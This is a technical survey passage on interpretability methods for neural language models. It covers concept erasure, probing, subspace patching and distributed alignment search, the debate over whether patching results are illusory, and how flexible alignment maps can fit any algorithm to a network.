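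The row for 500 dimensions also shows how widely HuBERT spreads information about phones. Probes recognised about 70% of phones from the speaker subspace and 83% from the 268 dimensions outside it.

### Overlapping concepts in arithmetic

The subspaces found for different concepts in the same activations may not be separate. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied 108 concepts involved in adding and multiplying two-digit numbers, such as the carries and the digits of the answer. They recorded activations at the equals sign in five layers each of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which gave 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept.

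They found the concept decodable in 1,445 of these, or 89%, but their criterion was fairly weak. It required the average activations for different values of the concept to vary more along at least one direction than they did when the values were randomly shuffled. It did not require accurate predictions on new problems.

Kumar and colleagues measured the smallest angle between the subspaces of each pair of concepts and compared it with the angles between random subspaces of the same sizes. On average, about 80% of pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication were closer together than random subspaces would be.

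Some of this overlap is unavoidable. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. The average activation for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the average activations for problems where the product of the last digits is 1, 21 or 81. The same holds for every other last digit, so the differences between the average activations for each last digit must lie within the subspace for the product of the last digits. A probe trained on the last digit of the answer may be reading that product.

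Kumar and colleagues checked for this by removing the subspaces of related concepts. They had found that the activations for a concept's values often form a regular shape, such as a helix. They counted the shape as the concept's own only if the statistical evidence for it grew after the removal, which happened in 19% of 1,330 cases. The rule is strict, because even a small loss of evidence means the shape is not counted as the concept's own, but very few cases were close to the boundary.

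They also found structure outside each concept's subspace, where the direction of greatest variance had on average 6 to 8 times as much variance as noise would produce, and in some cases 27 times. This shows that the subspace leaves out much of what the model represents at the equals sign. It isn't leakage in the sense used above, since the extra variance could belong to other concepts.

### Nonlinear traces after erasure

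A concept can also remain in a form that no linear probe detects. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender associations from word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

A class can still be identifiable after linear erasure because the erasure only has to make the class averages equal. Suppose a coordinate s is always 0 for singular subjects, and is 1 or −1 equally often for plural ones. Both averages are 0, so LEACE does not change s, but the absolute value of s always identifies the class.

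Kernelized erasure, which Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends linear erasure to such cases. It tries to remove the concept from the nonlinear features that a kernel method uses, such as squares and products of the activation's entries. But Belrose and colleagues report that erasure fitted to one kernel protects poorly against other kernels. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear decoder without damaging other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

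Information can reappear even when every classifier is linear up to its final step. Suppose s is 0 when the subject has one grammatical number and either 1 or −1 when it has the other. A classifier gives three options the scores s, −s and 0, then exponentiates and normalizes them to get probabilities, as a language model does. The third option gets a probability of 33% when s is 0 and 24% when s is 1 or −1. A second linear classifier trained on these probabilities can recover the subject's number perfectly, although no linear classifier trained on s could.

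Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied this problem in 2023 under the name log-linear guardedness. The problem matters for transformers because attention uses the same exponential step, and MLP layers are nonlinear too. Belrose and colleagues reply that networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces, so linear erasure may often be enough in practice. That is a reasonable assumption for erasing a concept, but an analyst who wants to show that the concept exists nowhere outside the subspace can't rely on it without evidence.

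### A definition based on the model's own predictions

All the leakage figures so far depend on a probe, which may rely on correlations in the data. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner and colleagues give an example in which even the correct subspace seems to fail. As in the first section's two-dimensional picture, one axis holds a verb's number and the other its dictionary form. Suppose the model produces only two verbs, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Removing the number axis leaves the dictionary form, and because "go" is always singular here and "walk" always plural, the remainder still carries all 0.88 bits about number. Reducing leakage to zero would require deleting the dictionary form as well.

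Guerner and colleagues solve this by mixing activations. They take the concept part of an activation from one context and the remainder from another, independently drawn context, and let the model predict the next word from the combination. In the example, the model would now also produce "go" and "walks". Knowing the dictionary form would no longer help predict the number, so the correct subspace would pass.

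Let C be the concept's value for the next word, X the word itself, h∥ the part of the activation in the subspace, and h⊥ the rest. The paper sets four conditions on the mutual information I between these variables in the mixed activations. The conditions roughly match the four measures above, but the names differ. "Containment" here means that the subspace holds nothing except the concept, which is closer to the measure called purity above.

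| Condition | Ideal | Similar to | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | I(C; h⊥) = 0 | Low leakage | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Encapsulation | I(C; h∥) = I(C; h) | High retention | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Containment | I(X; h∥ given C) = 0 | High purity | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Stability | I(X; h⊥ given C) = I(X; h given C) | Low interference | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The last two columns show results for verbal number in English, rescaled so that 1 is ideal. Scores can slightly exceed 1 because they are computed by dividing information in the mixed activations by information in ordinary ones. In both models, a single dimension found with LEACE held about half of the information about number. Removing that dimension left about a quarter of the information about number and almost all of the information about which verb comes next. Scores were worse for grammatical gender in a smaller French model, at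 0.57 for erasure and 0.34 for encapsulation.

Other one-dimensional subspaces might achieve higher scores than these. Guerner and colleagues used the new measure only to evaluate the subspaces LEACE found, because it requires sums over too many combinations of activations to use in a search. They could not tell whether the scores fell short because correlations led LEACE to the wrong subspace or because the encoding is nonlinear.

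The definition of Guerner and colleagues also disregards copies of a concept that later layers don't use. In the network with activations (c, c, n), later layers use only the second entry. A probe would find complete leakage from the second axis, because the first entry still reveals c. Under the definition, the second axis would satisfy the erasure condition, because the first entry doesn't affect the model's predictions.

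## Does changing a subspace show that the concept is stored there?

To find out which copies of a concept a network uses, an analyst has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. The analyst can remove the concept or replace its value with the one from another input. But either test can push the network into a state it never reaches by itself, so a change in the output doesn't always show how the network normally works.

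### Removing a concept

In 2020, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which tests whether a network uses a concept by removing it. The analyst erases the concept from one layer's activations, for instance with INLP, runs the rest of the network on the edited activations and measures how much the predictions change. The predictions should get worse if the network needs the concept for its task. If erasing the concept changes nothing, the network may not be using it, even though a probe can read it.

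This test works well on the first section's network with activations (c, c, n), where only removing the second entry changes the output.

The test can miss information that the network uses. Suppose the later layers instead output "plural" whenever h₁ + h₂ is positive. Removing either entry leaves a sum of c, which has the same sign as 2c, so the output stays the same. An analyst who removed one entry at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when one component of a language model is removed, later components that are normally inactive can perform its function.

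Removal can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. INLP can delete hundreds of dimensions, which could damage predictions whatever those dimensions contained. Analysts can check for this by deleting the same number of random dimensions. Even a precise erasure produces unusual activations. If c is always 1 or −1, setting it to 0 gives the later layers a value that no sentence produces.

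Some studies combine removal with other interventions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses erasure to test whether a subspace is necessary, and other interventions to test whether it affects the output and measure how few dimensions produce the effect. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) removes a subspace to test whether it is necessary and isolates it to test whether it is sufficient.

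### Replacing part of an activation

Subspace patching takes the new value from a real input, which lets the analyst predict a specific new output. For a single direction v of length 1, the first section's patching formula, h_B + P(h_A − h_B), becomes

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* reports that, for at least one concept in two language models, setting the activation's component in the concept's subspace gave precise control over that concept in the next word.

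Analysts usually don't know in advance which subspace to patch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by gradient descent.

DAS starts from an algorithm that the network might be following. For the earlier task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, an algorithm could first find whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then output the name in the other position. The position of the repeated name is this algorithm's intermediate variable.

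To test for this variable, we pair the sentence about Mary and John with a second one, such as "When Paul and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The repeated name, Paul, is the first of the two names here, while John is the second name in the original sentence. If we run the algorithm on the original sentence but set the variable to "first", it outputs "John" instead of "Mary". If a subspace of the network plays the same role as the variable, patching its value from the Paul sentence into the network's run on the original sentence should also make the network answer "John".

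DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and learns an orthogonal matrix R. It multiplies both activations by R, replaces the first k coordinates of one with those of the other, and multiplies the result by Rᵀ to return to the original coordinates. If R_k contains the first k rows of R, this is the same as patching with the projection P = R_kᵀR_k. DAS adjusts R over many pairs of inputs to minimize

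−log (probability of the answer that the algorithm predicts).

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses this method to look for two variables: the difference between two numbers and the difference between their units. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

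The training objective depends only on the output after the patch, not on whether the network normally writes the variable to the subspace or reads it from there.

### A patch that works through an unused direction

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network that takes a number x, computes the activation h = (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Since h₂ is always 0, the output is x, carried by h₃. The first entry, h₁, also contains x, but the output doesn't depend on h₁, so the paper calls the direction of h₁ disconnected. It calls the direction of h₂ dormant, because h₂ would affect the output if it changed.

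Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x′ = 3. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, their coordinates are 1/√2 and 3/√2. The difference is 2/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1, 0). The patched activation is therefore

(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1),

and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is exactly what we would expect if the line along v stored x, although h₃ still has its old value of 1. The difference in h₁ has pushed h₂ away from 0, and the output responds to h₂.

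| Part patched | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Line along (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Plane of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the whole plane in the last row has no effect, even though the plane contains the line in the row above. The patch copies both entries from a real activation, so h₂ stays at 0. If patching a small subspace has a large effect but patching a larger subspace that contains it has none, the small subspace may be working through a dormant direction.

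In the network with activations (c, c, n), patching along the diagonal turns (c, c, n) into (c′, c′, n). The network can produce this activation without patching, unlike (2, 1, 1), which no value of x produces.

### The test in GPT-2 Small

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task with repeated names. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model solves this task. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that position to determine which name to copy. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

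Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the 3,072 hidden neurons of that MLP and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names and sentence templates. For each sentence, they took the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name, and measured how much a patch reduced this difference:

1 − (difference after the patch) / (difference before the patch).

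The result is 0% if the patch has no effect. A result above 100% means that the model on average favors the repeated name, which is the patch's intended effect. A negative result means that the patch has made the model more confident in its original answer.

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Nothing in the null space can affect the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues therefore removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in the null space and patched along what remained.

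| Part patched | Reduction in score difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results match the pattern in the invented network. Patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's confidence in its original answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on a component that the output matrix discards. The layer's output barely distinguished the two positions before the patch but distinguished them strongly afterward.

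One dimension might have been too few to capture the MLP's representation, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the test with 100. The reduction was 62%. It fell to 17% when they patched the null-space parts and the remaining parts as separate directions, which stops one from causing changes in the other.

They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights. To avoid disrupting the model, they kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that the patch caused in the random one. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than before. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so this result depends more on the layer's place in the network than on what the layer computes.

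The residual stream already carries the position when it reaches the MLP. The MLP's neurons mix the stream's contents, but the position can usually still be read from them. The output matrix can write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that later heads read, so DAS can combine a direction that reveals the position with one that changes what those heads receive. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such combined directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream.

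The residual-stream direction has better support, although its null-space check was less strict. No direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is in the null space of every later component, so the researchers checked the direction against only the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads read. A random direction would have about half its length in those dimensions, while the DAS direction had 91%. The DAS direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' attention. In ordinary runs, only the heads known to send the position signal wrote different values along it for the two positions. These results show where the signal comes from and what uses it, which the patch alone could not.

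### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept much of this evidence but reject the word "illusion". They argue the null-space test would also rule out explanations that everyone accepts.

Their example is h₃ in the invented network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output ignores changes perpendicular to them. The accepted direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part in the null space and a remainder:

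(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

With x = 1 and x′ = 3, the activations differ by (2, 0, 2), whose dot product with the remainder is 0.4. Patching along the remainder therefore adds 0.4 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.16, 0.08), which raises the output from 1 to 1.4. Patching along the full direction raises it to 3, so the remainder has only 20% of the effect, and even h₃ counts as illusory by this test.

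But the 20% depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1, while the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the patched activation is (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output is 3, so the remainder has the full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but by this arithmetic it makes the illusion smaller.

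Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network, though. The output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the null-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same line as before. With rescaling, the accepted and suspicious directions both keep their full effect. Without it, the suspicious direction keeps 40% and the accepted one only 20%. Either way, the test doesn't single out the suspicious direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix uses 768 dimensions, but Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space component is not enough to discredit a direction, because activations normally vary along some directions that don't affect later layers.

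They also argue that DAS failed to find the name position in the MLP. Patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, whereas interchange intervention accuracy was around 85% in their own study of the language model Alpaca, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. The score difference can fall by a large percentage without changing any answers. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the score difference falls by about 50%, but the correct name is still more likely.

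GPT-2's case was less trivial than this. The average score difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name. Reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Several heads normally send the position signal, so we wouldn't expect changing one component to switch many answers. Still, an analyst who required high interchange intervention accuracy would not have accepted the MLP direction as the place where GPT-2 stores the position.

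Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, with about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Within layer 8, accuracy was 11% in the layer's input, 48% in the attention block's output and 69% in the layer's output. No single attention head was enough, which suggests that the signal is spread across several heads. The two groups therefore largely agree about where GPT-2 represents the position, but disagree about what to call the effect in the MLP.

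### Whether coordinates matter

Makelov and colleagues concede that in their invented network, the label "illusory" depends on the choice of coordinates. Consider three new perpendicular axes:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6, d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3.

In these coordinates, the activation is (x/√2, −3x/√6, 0), and the output is √2 times the first coordinate plus √3 times the third. The signal now passes through d₁, the direction previously called illusory. The second direction is disconnected and the third is dormant. The network computes the same function in both sets of coordinates, so no experiment on its inputs and outputs could show that one description is right and the other wrong.

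The computation can also be described using the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, and in this description the suspicious direction always takes part. The activation has the coordinate x/√2 along both directions, and the output multiplies these coordinates by √2 and −√2. The resulting contributions, x and −x, cancel, so the output x comes from h₃. Patching only one direction disrupts the cancellation. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways.

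Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2, a rotation like this would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the part of the residual stream that bypasses them. They consider MLPs and attention heads natural units because researchers have often found that they perform different functions. They also doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because if cancelling signals counted as storage, even an untrained MLP would store the name position.

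This is a good reason to prefer their description of GPT-2, but it depends on evidence other than the patching result. The concession weakens the claim that the direction is illusory, but it doesn't make patching better evidence of storage. If the same patching result fits two descriptions that place the signal in different directions, it can't show which direction stores the signal.

Some later studies make more cautious claims. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares learned subspaces with random ones and with patches that don't target the proposed mechanism, and counts only the effect beyond these baselines. It also reports a double dissociation between subspaces trained to control what a model reports and those trained to control its reasoning. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) finds a 32-dimensional subspace with moderate control over answers to arithmetic problems, but does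 not claim that only this subspace determines them. A subspace that controls one concept may also affect others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering a single feature often affects many concepts, even when the features barely interact.

### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

A similar problem arises when researchers change a network's weights. Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to find the layers where a language model recalls facts. Their editing method, ROME, then changes one MLP's output matrix W to

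W′ = W + abᵀ.

For an activation h, this adds (b·h)a to the layer's output. ROME sets the vector b so that b·h is 1 for the subject of the fact, such as the Eiffel Tower, and usually small for other inputs. It sets the vector a so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris".

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits to a fact also succeed in layers where tracing does not locate it. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should succeed only in the layers that store that fact.

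Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that patches and edits can have the same effect. Let h_A be the MLP's activation for the Eiffel Tower and h_B its activation for the Colosseum. Patching from B into A along v changes the MLP's output by

((h_B − h_A)·v)Wv.

If we set a equal to this vector and choose b so that b·h_A = 1, the edit changes the output for the Eiffel Tower by exactly the same amount. So wherever a patch can change the answer, an edit can too, even if the patch works through a dormant direction. The layer doesn't have to store the tower's location as long as it distinguishes the subject and can influence the later layers.

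Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts. Patching directions found by DAS often changed the answers, but patching the whole MLP did not, and neither did patching the directions without their null-space parts. They also approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction, which were similar to the edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the null-space part, these interventions scored below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

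Wu and colleagues object that each DAS direction was trained on one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction could force the model to give one particular answer, so it isn't good evidence that the model has a general variable for a landmark's location. This is a serious criticism of the patching experiment, but it matters less for the comparison with ROME, because ROME also edits one fact at a time and the formula doesn't require the patch to work on other facts.

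ROME's edits can still be successful, since editing is meant to change what the model does, but their success doesn't show where the original fact was stored. Other researchers found that edits often fail to change related facts. A model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still give directions for reaching it in France. We might expect this if an edit adds a new response without changing all of the model's other information about the tower.

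### Truth or the model's answer

Even if a subspace is part of the network's normal computation, patching may not show which concept it represents. Suppose a model judges whether equations such as "17 + 25 = 43" are true. We patch a subspace from an equation the model correctly accepts into one it rejects, and the model now answers "true". The subspace might represent whether the equation is correct, or just the answer the model is about to give. These are the same whenever the model is right, so we can only tell them apart using equations the model gets wrong.

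*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, used distributed alignment search (DAS) on three instruction-tuned language models. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent arithmetic truth, because changing it could turn the models' wrong answers into right ones. On new examples, however, a probe trained to read the correct answer from the subspace did no better than chance, while one trained to read the model's own answer was always right. The paper concludes that the subspace represents a bias towards one of the model's answers rather than the truth.

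The probe for truth must have been tested on examples where the model's answers were only weakly related to the truth. If the model had been right 90% of the time, a probe that read its answers perfectly could also have been right about the equations 90% of the time. If the model had made no mistakes on the test set, both probes could have been perfect. The experiment is informative because it tests the probes on examples where the model's answers differ from the truth.

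Although this subspace could control the answer in one setting, the models did not need it to reach the right answer in another. When they wrote out their reasoning first, their answers improved by a route that bypassed the subspace.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that judge whether a program is correct. It trains DAS only on programs that the model classifies correctly, and interprets the result as a test of whether the subspace controls the model's verdict, not of how often that verdict is right.

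### Patching a subspace and its complement

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the useful information lies in one subspace. The paper studies how a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, if the examples pair countries with their capitals, the model should give the capital of another country when prompted with that country's name.

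Their hypothesis comes from a simple regression problem. Suppose the correct output for an input x is w·x, and the weights for every task have the form w = Uβ, where the columns of U span a small subspace. Then

w·x = β·(Uᵀx),

so a learner only needs to estimate the few numbers in β and can ignore everything in x outside the subspace. Tang and colleagues don't claim that this proves anything about transformers, but it suggests looking for a small subspace that carries the task.

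They gave Llama-3-8B prompts that each contained 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as country and capital. They also made corrupted prompts, for example by shuffling the answers, so that the examples no longer followed one rule. To find the subspace, they calculated the covariance between the activations at layer 30 and the target outputs, and kept the 73 directions that accounted for at least 98% of its squared size. Unlike DAS, this method doesn't choose directions by their effect when patched.

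They then patched activations from clean prompts into corrupted ones for the same question.

| Part patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

Accuracy on clean prompts was 66.0%, so patching less than 2% of the dimensions restored most of the lost accuracy, while patching the rest restored none. This is stronger evidence about where the concept is stored than the result for the MLP direction in GPT-2, because patching the whole activation has the expected effect and patching the complement does not. The subspace is also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running such tests.

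Tang and colleagues also replaced one relation with another. Patching the learned 73-dimensional subspace made the model follow the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% without a patch. Patching a random subspace of the same size did so in 2.3% of cases, and patching one from an unrelated task in 3.3%. The effect therefore didn't come simply from changing that many dimensions.

The result for the complement shows that it can't restore the task while the concept subspace stays corrupted. The complement might still contain correct information about the task that the corrupted signal in the subspace overrides. Probing the complement, or removing the concept subspace from a clean run, would test this separately. Tang and colleagues also caution that their results don't recover the full circuit the model uses.

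This experiment gives better evidence than the arithmetic study about where the controlling information is, but weaker evidence about what it represents. Layer 30 is near the end of Llama's 32 layers, and Tang and colleagues chose the subspace for its relation to the target outputs, so the subspace could represent the answer the model is about to give instead of the rule it has inferred. The activation that supplies the patch may already contain the right answer, because the main patches use the same question in both runs and the swaps use two relations of the same entity.

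Patching between prompts about different entities could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose we patch the subspace's activations from a prompt about the capital of France into a prompt about the language of Japan. The model should output "Tokyo" if the subspace represents the relation, and "Paris" if it represents the answer.

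## How much transformation can an analyst add before the result says nothing about the model?

The patching experiments described so far changed linear subspaces. An analyst who suspects that a concept is encoded nonlinearly can first transform the activations, then read or patch the result. A weak transformation may miss the concept, but a strong one can itself compute the concept from whatever information about the input the activations preserve. For example, a decoder attached to a random network could in principle reconstruct the input sentence, parse it and classify its subject as plural.

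### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family V of permitted decoders. A decoder that gives the correct value a probability p pays a cost of −log₂ p bits. Let H_V(C) be the lowest average cost that any decoder in V can achieve for the concept C without the activation H, and H_V(C | H) the lowest with it. The usable information is

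I_V(H → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | H).

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information, but for smaller families it can be much lower. For example, the entries of the earlier activations (x, y) match half the time. No logistic regression on x and y can predict whether they match better than by giving both answers a probability of 50%, so the usable information about the match is 0 bits. After an MLP layer adds xy as a third entry, the usable information is 1 bit.

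The layer can't have added any mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. Usable information rises because the layer has done computation that linear decoders can't do. Usable information therefore describes what layers accomplish better than mutual information does, but its value depends on V, the family of decoders allowed, and the definition doesn't tell the analyst which V to choose.

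### Paying for the decoder

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow complex decoders but measure the effort of finding them. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels without using the activations. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to compress the next block, and retrain after each one. The total number of bits sent is the description length.

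Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half of them "plural". One probe guesses at chance for the first 50 labels, then predicts the rest with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence. The first 50 labels take 1 bit each to encode and the later ones take 0.286 bits on average, so the total is 50 + 950 × 0.286 ≈ 322 bits. Another probe needs 500 labels to reach the same accuracy, and its total is 643 bits. The second probe's description length is greater because it had to learn much more from the labels, even though both probes reach the same final accuracy.

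Memorising makes the code longer under this scheme. Each word in Hewitt and Liang's control task has a random tag, so a probe can't predict a word's tag until it has seen that word with its tag. But the analyst still chooses the type of probe, and a type that happens to suit the task will produce a shorter code for any network.

Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex it is, because any probe's average loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activation and the concept, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

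This is correct if the goal is to measure mutual information, but that quantity hardly depends on the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different texts different activations at every layer. The proof takes the activations of all tokens together and ignores rounding. A perfect decoder could therefore recover the text, and every property of it, from an untrained network. In another 2020 paper, Pimentel and other co-authors proposed reporting the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity instead of a single score.

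### Alignment maps

Interventions can also have this problem, even though the network produces the output itself, because a flexible transformation can determine what the network receives after the patch.

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that converts a layer's activations to new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of a proposed algorithm. To patch a variable, the analyst computes φ(h_A) and φ(h_B), copies the variable's coordinates from φ(h_A) into φ(h_B), and applies φ⁻¹ to get an activation the network can continue from. In the alignment search described earlier, φ was multiplication by an orthogonal matrix.

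The usual score is again interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows how a high score can mislead. The circuit does the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Let a be 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the right pair, so the correct answer is ab. The circuit computes ab directly from the four objects, without computing b separately. Its hidden values are (a, ab), and it outputs ab without ever using its copy of a.

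Let φ(u, v) = (u, uv). This turns (a, ab) into (a, b), because a × ab = b. The result looks like the middle step of an algorithm that judges each pair and then compares the judgements. If we patch in a′ from another input, we get (a′, b), and φ⁻¹ turns this into (a′, a′b). The circuit then outputs a′b, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The IIA is 100%, but φ⁻¹ computed the comparison. Patching with a linear projection of the original values can't give the predicted answer for every pair of inputs.

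### Why every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ gives a perfect match between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation that leads the network to give that answer.
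- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A case with one layer and one variable shows why the theorem holds. We can number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Different inputs have different activations, so φ can map the activation for input n to (n, n). The first coordinate belongs to the variable and the second is left over. Either coordinate identifies the input, so either determines the variable's value.

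Patching the variable from input 3 into input 5 gives (3, 5), which no input produces by itself, so we can choose what φ⁻¹ returns for it. The algorithm specifies an answer for this combination, and by the third assumption some activation makes the network output that answer. We let φ⁻¹ return such an activation and do the same for every other combination. There are always enough unused activations to keep φ invertible, because small changes to an activation that produces an answer by a clear margin don't change the answer. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

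The map therefore encodes the correct result for every possible patch. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data. A linear map can't be built this way, because its values on a set of activations that spans the space determine its values everywhere else.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues next trained alignment maps. For the nonlinear maps, they used reversible networks, in which each layer adds a function of one half of its input to the other half, so subtracting that function undoes the layer.

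The first test used a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, that compared two pairs of objects with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the algorithm that judges each pair separately fitted much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. An analyst using only these maps would conclude that the two judgements are easiest to find early in the network, but with more flexible, nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in all three layers.

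Another algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with every type of map, about the score expected from guessing yes or no. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so the reversible network was probably too small to express it. It could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million, its accuracy on the training examples did not exceed 55%. The model being analysed still gave different inputs different activations, though some were very close. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two judgements were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose judgements differed.

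The most complex maps also exceeded 80% on networks with random weights, in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because a random network doesn't solve the task.

The results were more extreme when the task was to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and patched half the dimensions in a middle layer. The algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models, which have no knowledge of names or sentences. Among the fully trained models, only the two largest had learned the task, and the algorithm fitted the two smallest less well than it fitted their randomly initialised versions.

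For the largest model, the map needed to be less complex as training went on:

| Type of map | Fit to the algorithm during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Eventually perfect |
| Linear | Nearly perfect only at the end, rising roughly with the model's own accuracy |

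The model began to master the task at around step 3,000. The linear map's scores follow this change fairly closely, but the 8-layer map's scores don't reflect it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for a linear representation, but say they can't justify that formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also help solve the task.

A further test suggests that the complex maps worked on the random model by learning the specific names in the training sentences. The original test sentences were new but reused those names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could not find a map that worked on the random model. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still fitted perfectly and a linear one fitted fairly well.

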